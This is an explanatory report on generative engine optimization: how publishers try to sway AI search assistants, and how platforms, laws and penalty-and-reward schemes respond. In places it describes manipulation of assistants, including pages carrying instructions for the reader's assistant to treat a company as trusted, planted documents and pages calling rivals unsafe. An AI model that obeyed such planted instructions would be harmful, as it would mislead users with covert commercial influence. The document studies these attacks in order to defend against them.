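Training a model to respond differently to style does not teach it which sources to trust. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) observes that an assistant with perfect citations still depends on trustworthy sources, and that retrieval research has paid little attention to whether sources deserve trust. A service can restrict itself to a vetted collection, but then it can't answer every question.

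Credibility-aware training would give the model conflicting texts, each with a credibility label, and reward it for giving more weight to the more credible ones. Reliable labels are hard to produce, since the aspartame experiment showed that a model's own credibility ratings are unreliable. Wan and colleagues add that people differ in which websites they trust, and that users may not want a model to decide for them. *CrEst* (2025) proposes estimating credibility by weak supervision, combining imperfect automatic signals instead of using labels checked by hand.

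*Source-Aware Reranking* ranks pages partly by credibility and leaves the answering model unchanged. Its test of planted documents covers only attacks in which the type of source shows that the document is unreliable, so it doesn't cover text planted on a respected newspaper's site.

There is little evidence yet on the benefits and drawbacks of credibility training on the open web. In the closest study, Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned one small model without using web pages.

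### When style is evidence

Style often goes with quality, so a model that ignores it loses useful information. A longer answer may be longer because it is complete. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges correctly preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. Confidence can be informative too. Fein and colleagues labeled answers as low, medium or high confidence, and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and the model's accuracy. In one model, fully removing the preference for confident labels cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. In another, the same correction raised it from 0.18 to 0.39.

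But these correlations come from writers who weren't trying to influence the model. Once sellers know that the model prefers a feature, they add it to good and bad pages alike, as spammers did with keywords and links. How hard a feature is to fake therefore matters more than how well it tracks quality today. Repeating the question or changing a date takes almost no effort, so a model loses little by ignoring either. Completeness takes work, and a correction for length should leave the preference for completeness intact. Partial corrections can help here. At half strength, Fein's correction left the first model's correlation at 0.35 and still raised the second's to 0.33.

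### Checking a new model version

Most operators rent their model and can't retrain it, but its preferences may change when the supplier updates it, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's preferred shelf position did. Operators can check for such changes with the tests of wording and source names described earlier.

1. Keep a private set of saved questions and contexts, with matched versions of a page that differ in one feature. Include features that no one has tried to correct.
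2. Before the old version disappears, run the set on both versions during the same week, with identical instructions and settings.
3. Run the old version twice, to measure the variation due to chance.
4. If a model grades the answers, keep that judge fixed, or its own update may look like a change in the assistant.
5. Record accuracy, length and stated confidence as well, since a preference may have moved elsewhere.

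Suppose repeating the question raises a camera's recommendation rate by 12 percentage points with the old version of the model and by 5 with the new one, a drop of 7 points. The operator tested 60 reviews, and the drop varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 25 ÷ √60, or about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 1 to 13 points. The preference has probably weakened, but the operator should confirm this on fresh reviews.

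Soumik has released 375 test pairs that others can rerun as models change. The pairs measure what a model prefers when it acts as a judge, so they can supplement a test on web pages but not replace it. Any confirmed change in a model's preferences is also a reason to retest the assistant's filters and written guidance, because the operator tuned them to the old model.

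## Setting rules and rewards for publishers

An operator that can't train away a model's preferences can still change what publishers gain by exploiting them. It can set rules, punish publishers who break them, and reward pages that help readers. But first it has to distinguish fair optimization from manipulation, which is hard because both involve editing the same text for the same purpose. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes honest and malicious publishers as both pursuing visibility but under different constraints, since only honest publishers give up visibility that would require a false claim.

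### Four tests and some hard cases

Martinez's four conditions for a legitimate rewrite can serve as tests of a page, which must pass all four. The conditions cover the page's facts and their qualifications, its evidence, any instructions to the model, and its disclosure of commercial interest, which includes not inventing faults in competitors.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found clearly fail the instructions test because they contained an instruction for the reader's assistant to remember a company as a trusted source, but other cases are harder to judge.

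Suppose a camera maker adds a true statistic to its page only because models favor pages with statistics. The page passes Martinez's tests, which concern what it contains and not whether the maker wanted visibility. But a true number can still mislead. If the maker advertises 900 shots per charge without mentioning that this requires switching the screen off, the page fails the facts test.

A page that repeats likely questions also passes if its answers are true. "Is this camera waterproof?" is a useful heading when the next line gives the camera's depth limit. The technique becomes abusive when a publisher creates many similar pages for similar searches, such as one per city, only to funnel visitors elsewhere. Google treats this as spam.

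Whether a camera maker can fairly rank its own model first in a list of the "best" cameras depends mostly on disclosure. When the list appears on the maker's website under its name, readers can see who is recommending what. Such a list can be acceptable if it compares real specifications and describes rivals fairly. It is unacceptable if the maker publishes it on a site that poses as an independent reviewer. Even an honest list can mislead people later, since an assistant may repeat the ranking without mentioning who wrote it.

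A paid forum post fails the disclosure test unless the writer reveals the payment, and it fails the evidence test if the writer never used the product. A truthful post that discloses the payment could pass all four tests, but the forum's moderators might still delete it.

The ban on inventing faults in competitors matters more for assistants than for ordinary search. Nestaas and colleagues know of no clear black-hat method for lowering a competitor's search rank, apart from removing links to its site. With an assistant, a page that calls a rival's site unsafe may be enough to make the model ignore that site.

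Nestaas and colleagues also object that persuasive text may not break any rule. SEO guidance has long encouraged site owners to match their pages to what people search for. The shop in their smartphone example does this, and a platform that wanted to stop it might have to determine whether the shop's claim is true. Under Martinez's tests, somebody still has to check the facts, but the tests separate the easier checks from the harder ones. Software can look for instructions to the model, and other sources can sometimes confirm or refute a fact. A missing disclosure is the hardest to catch, because the page may not show that anyone paid for it.

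### What the search companies forbid

PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google extended its spam rules to AI answers on May 15, 2026, without adding new rules. Sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into those answers risk action from Google, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google uses software and human reviewers to find violations, and can lower a site's rank or remove it from search results. The policy wording covers AI responses in Google Search and doesn't mention the separate Gemini app.

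Because the rules predate AI answers, they fit some of the new tactics poorly. Google's link rules forbid paying for a post with a link, or giving someone a free product in exchange for a review with a link. The seller can comply by adding a *nofollow* tag to the link. But an assistant can pick up a brand name from a forum post with no link. Google's separate rule on spammy user posts may cover such a post, though its examples are mainly obviously spammy accounts, comments and files.

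Google has also changed its policy on third-party pages that benefit from an established site's reputation. In November 2024 it said that such content remained third-party however much the host was involved. By November 2026, its reviewers were asking whether the host had contributed enough to integrate the content with the rest of the site. They consider the design, the quality, the stated author and whether the same text appears elsewhere, and no single factor is decisive. Google would probably allow a newspaper's coupon section if the newspaper helps to curate it, links to it from its articles and takes responsibility for it. It would probably act against an unsigned article about cannabis oil on a business publication's site that copies a marketplace's text and can't be reached from any menu.

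The penalty for these third-party pages depends on where the searcher is. Outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Google may penalize them manually. Inside the EEA, Google may only treat them as separate from the main site, so that they rank on their own merits. It has promised to lift its earlier penalties there. Site owners everywhere can appeal, and eligible ones can then take the dispute to mediation.

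Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had earlier threatened, in 2024, to demote or delist sites that attempted prompt injection, as Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* reported. Bing rewrote its guidelines in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the rules on abuse now also cover content made to trigger citations or AI responses, and a full section deals with prompt injection and AI manipulation.

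Microsoft doesn't object to GEO itself. Bing's *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* describes it as understanding how AI-driven experiences use content, and announces tools that show publishers how their content contributes to answers. A publisher may study its citations and try to earn more, but may not create abusive content to trigger them. Whether content is abusive often depends on the publisher's purpose, which Bing can only infer.

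### Consumer law

Consumer law applies to sellers even on platforms that have no rules about AI answers. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. They also may not pay for reviews on the condition that the reviews are positive, or present a review site they control as independent. The last ban covers the camera maker that poses as an independent reviewer. A knowing violation can cost more than $50,000. The FTC's older guides on endorsements also require clear disclosure of payments and other connections that readers wouldn't expect.

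Since April 2025, the United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and reviews that hide a payment. Sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep them out. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. British law also bans paid editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear.

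Regulators have used these powers, or the laws they replaced, mostly against ordinary review fraud. Google and Amazon each promised the CMA in 2025 to do more against fake reviews, after investigations that began under the older law. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its review rule. None of these actions concerned text written to sway an assistant.

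These laws don't directly address cases where an assistant repeats a blogger's paid recommendation but leaves out the blogger's disclosure. The seller and the blogger have followed the rules, but the person who reads the answer doesn't know about the payment. Wen and colleagues want regulators to extend disclosure rules to assistants' answers and to make clear that hidden commercial influence in an answer can count as deceptive marketing.

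Wen and colleagues propose that the assistant show a label when a source it used has a commercial connection. To keep false alarms rare, only clear signals would trigger the label, such as an affiliate link or the tag that marks a link as sponsored. The label would also state that a commercial connection doesn't make a claim wrong. Critics reply that such labels are unreliable and also reduce trust in accurate information. Wen and colleagues answer that operators can set a strict threshold and test the labels on users before adopting them.

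Another weakness of the proposal is that the clear signals come mostly from publishers who are open about their commercial ties. An agency that plants unmarked praise on other companies' blogs leaves no affiliate link or tag, so its posts would carry no label and might look more independent than the labeled ones. Wen and colleagues themselves warn that sellers who hide their motives can outcompete those who advertise openly. Labels would therefore need to come with penalties for hidden promotion.

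### Why a platform may stop penalizing manipulation

A penalty for manipulation can also hurt good pages. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models this conflict as a repeated game between a publisher and a platform. In each round, the publisher looks at the platform's current defense and rewrites some pages to get more citations. The platform then compares the old and new versions, works out which techniques the publisher used, and adjusts its defense.

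Each page has a level of quality, meaning content that is useful to readers, and a level of manipulation, meaning features that are there to attract citations. The platform gives the page this score:

score = quality weight × quality − penalty × manipulation + other factors

The formula that GEO Defender uses for shares also converts the scores into chances of being cited. With a penalty of 0.2, a page with one extra unit of manipulation is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, times as likely to be cited as an otherwise identical page.

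The platform wants to reduce citations of rewritten pages without suppressing good ones. Xu and colleagues derive the penalty that balances the two:

best penalty = (B − cost factor × correlation) ÷ (Q + γ), or zero if the result is negative

*B* is how quickly a small penalty reduces citations of the rewritten pages. The cost factor grows with the harm the platform sees in suppressing good pages, the weight it puts on quality, and how much pages differ in quality and manipulation. The correlation is between those two traits. In the denominator, *Q* describes how the penalty's effect changes as the penalty grows, and γ is the platform's cost of using a strong defense.

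Suppose *B* is 0.4, the cost factor is 0.8 and the denominator is 1. If quality and manipulation have a correlation of 0.25, the best penalty is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5, or zero, and it stays at zero for any higher correlation because the best pages are so often heavily optimized that a penalty would do more harm than good. This could happen if most good publishers hired GEO agencies. The formula is an approximation for small penalties, so it is more useful for understanding the platform's dilemma than for choosing the penalty in a real engine.

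Even a positive penalty may achieve little. In the model, the effect of updating the defense is proportional to the product of how accurately the platform has identified the publisher's techniques, how much manipulation the pages contain, and the size of the penalty. If the platform has completely misidentified the techniques, even a large penalty has no effect.

Xu and colleagues also simulated five rounds on shopping questions. The publisher used AutoGEO, the rule-learning optimizer described earlier, and the platform warned the answering model about manipulation. After the first few rounds, the rewritten pages were worse than the originals and had accumulated unsupported claims. The answers also became worse than they were without any rewriting.

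### Paying publishers in citations for checkable facts

Penalties discourage bad practices but give publishers no reason to improve a page. Xu and colleagues therefore add a reward for facts that the platform can check. A language model compares the old and new versions of a page and counts the facts that the old version supports and the new one makes easier to find. In their example, a rewrite earns credit for stating a pair of earbuds' eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and weight, but not for calling them "industry-leading".

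The platform subtracts this credit from a suspicion score:

final suspicion = match with known manipulation techniques × size of the edit − reward strength × (credit per fact × number of facts, up to a limit)

A page with a match of 0.6 and an edit size of 0.5 has a suspicion of 0.3. If each fact earns 0.1 and the reward strength is 1, three facts cancel the suspicion. The platform puts the least suspicious pages first in the context and warns the model about the techniques it has found. It doesn't remove any page, so the model can still cite a suspicious one that has essential information.

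The researchers compared this system with three other defenses, on three sets of questions and three answering models. They added up two percentages. The rollback is the share of the rewritten page's undefended visibility that the defense takes away. The exposure change compares the page's visibility under the defense with its visibility before any rewriting. These are the results for shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

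| Defense | Rollback | Exposure change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Deleting GEO-style phrases | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Reward for checkable facts | 14.4 | +2.2 | 16.6 |

The reward system had the highest sum in all nine combinations. It beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points, with a range of 2.2 to 24.1. Publishers' exposure also stayed within five percentage points of its original level every time.

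However, the sum is a poor measure of protection. Suppose a page has 20% of the visibility before a rewrite and 25% after it. A defense that restores the page to 20% scores 20 for rollback and 0 for exposure, a total of 20. Removing the page scores 100 for rollback and −100 for exposure, a total of 0. Doing nothing scores 0 for rollback and 25 for exposure, a total of 25, which is the best score. The 12.1-point advantage therefore doesn't show how much manipulation the system prevents.

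Direct ratings of the shopping pages and answers are more informative, and they show smaller gains. A language model rated the factual accuracy of the rewritten pages at 0.820 under the reward system and 0.778 to 0.788 under the other defenses. Answer quality averaged 0.520 under the reward system and 0.506 to 0.515 under the others. The reward seems to lead publishers to write more accurate pages, but readers of the answers benefit little.

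Publishers can also exploit a reward. When the researchers removed the suspicion penalty and kept the reward, the sum turned negative, because the publisher collected credit while continuing to manipulate. With both in place, the system lost some of its advantage after the researchers told the publisher exactly how it worked, but it still did much better than a prompt warning.

The main weakness is that the platform needs an earlier version of the page. Xu and colleagues argue that one is often available, citing an old study of the web in which about 40% of pages changed within a week and about 8% were new. But a new page can't earn the reward, however many facts it contains. Under the published algorithm, a new page also avoids the suspicion penalty, because the platform multiplies that penalty by the size of the latest edit and treats an unobserved edit as zero. A seller could therefore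 avoid the penalty by publishing the promotional text at a new address. The $14 campaign on Chinese sites consisted entirely of new posts.

The earlier version may be wrong. If a camera maker's original page falsely calls the camera waterproof, a rewrite that makes the claim more prominent could earn credit. A publisher that adds a true statistic from a new study would get no credit for it, because the old page doesn't support it. Checking claims against other pages can be worse. In one test, the publisher created a second page to back up its invented claims, and many of them passed when checked against that page. An operator could use trusted outside sources instead, but Xu and colleagues leave that for future work.

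### When rivals hold back

Sellers might also refrain from attacking if they expect rivals to retaliate. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) analyzes two sellers of equivalent products who compete repeatedly. If neither attacks, each gets half the market. An attack costs a share *c* of the market's value in one period and wins the whole market with probability *p*. If both attacks succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value because the answers have become less useful.

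Suppose each seller holds back until the other attacks, after which both attack forever. They will keep the peace only if they care enough about future sales:

minimum patience = (p − 2c) ÷ (p + (1 − β) × p²)

Patience is the present value of a dollar earned next period, so a seller with a patience of 0.6 values that dollar at 60 cents. The table applies the formula with β = 0.4.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Minimum patience, cost 0.05 | Minimum patience, cost 0.15 |
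|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.45 | No reason to attack |

When attacks cost less, a defense that cuts their success rate from 100% to 50% makes it harder for publishers to keep refraining from them, because an attack is still tempting but retaliation does less damage. At the higher cost, the same defense makes restraint easier to maintain. Raising the cost of attacks also makes restraint easier in every row.

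A limit on the success rate can also have no effect. With a patience of 0.6 and a cost of 0.05, the most profitable attack succeeds about 56% of the time, so a defense that limits success to 70% doesn't affect the seller. Raising the cost to 0.06 would make every attack unprofitable. The cost should also recur. If sellers pay it only once, the minimum patience for a 50% success rate and a cost of 0.05 rises from 0.62 to 0.73.

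Real attacks may cost too little for sellers to keep refraining from them. Hu cites preparation costs of $15 to $450 in an earlier experiment. If a type of question earns a seller $100,000 per period, even $450 is only 0.45% of those earnings. To deter attacks, a platform would have to add a much larger expected loss, for example by excluding sellers it catches.

The model also assumes that each seller can see whether the other attacked. Real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic, and may mistake a random drop for an attack. Hu treats perfect observation as the best case for cooperation. When sellers differ, the outcome depends on the one most tempted to attack, often the seller with the lowest costs or the least interest in the future. A fraudster with a disposable website, for example, has low costs and little interest in the future.

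### Protecting small publishers

Penalties that deter a large company can ruin a small one, since few sites recover from them as quickly as BMW did. A small camera maker may also have few independent reviews, so an assistant that gives little weight to sellers' own descriptions has not much else to draw on. But lenient rules favor companies that can publish huge amounts of text, as Martinez points out. An operator should therefore check how a rule affects competition and the variety of sources, as well as how much manipulation it stops.

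An overall error rate can hide a filter's effect on small publishers. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 honest pages, 200 of them from small publishers, and finds that its filter wrongly demoted 30. If 20 of those 30 came from small publishers, the error rate is 3% overall but 10% for small publishers and about 1% for the rest.

The mildest useful penalty is to remove the advantage the publisher gained. Google does this with third-party pages in Europe, where it ranks a site's casino section against other casino pages without lowering the rest of the site. An operator could reserve exclusion for proven cases of invented evidence, hidden commands or repeated undisclosed promotion. It should tell the publisher which test the page failed and offer an appeal, because a small business can't correct an error it doesn't know about.

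Martinez also suggests certifying optimized pages. A certificate would confirm that a rewrite preserves the facts and sources, contains no instructions to the model and remains readable, but it wouldn't guarantee a higher rank. It could help an unknown publisher show that its page is honest. But if the checks were expensive, large companies would get certified first, so an operator should not demote a page just because it has no certificate.
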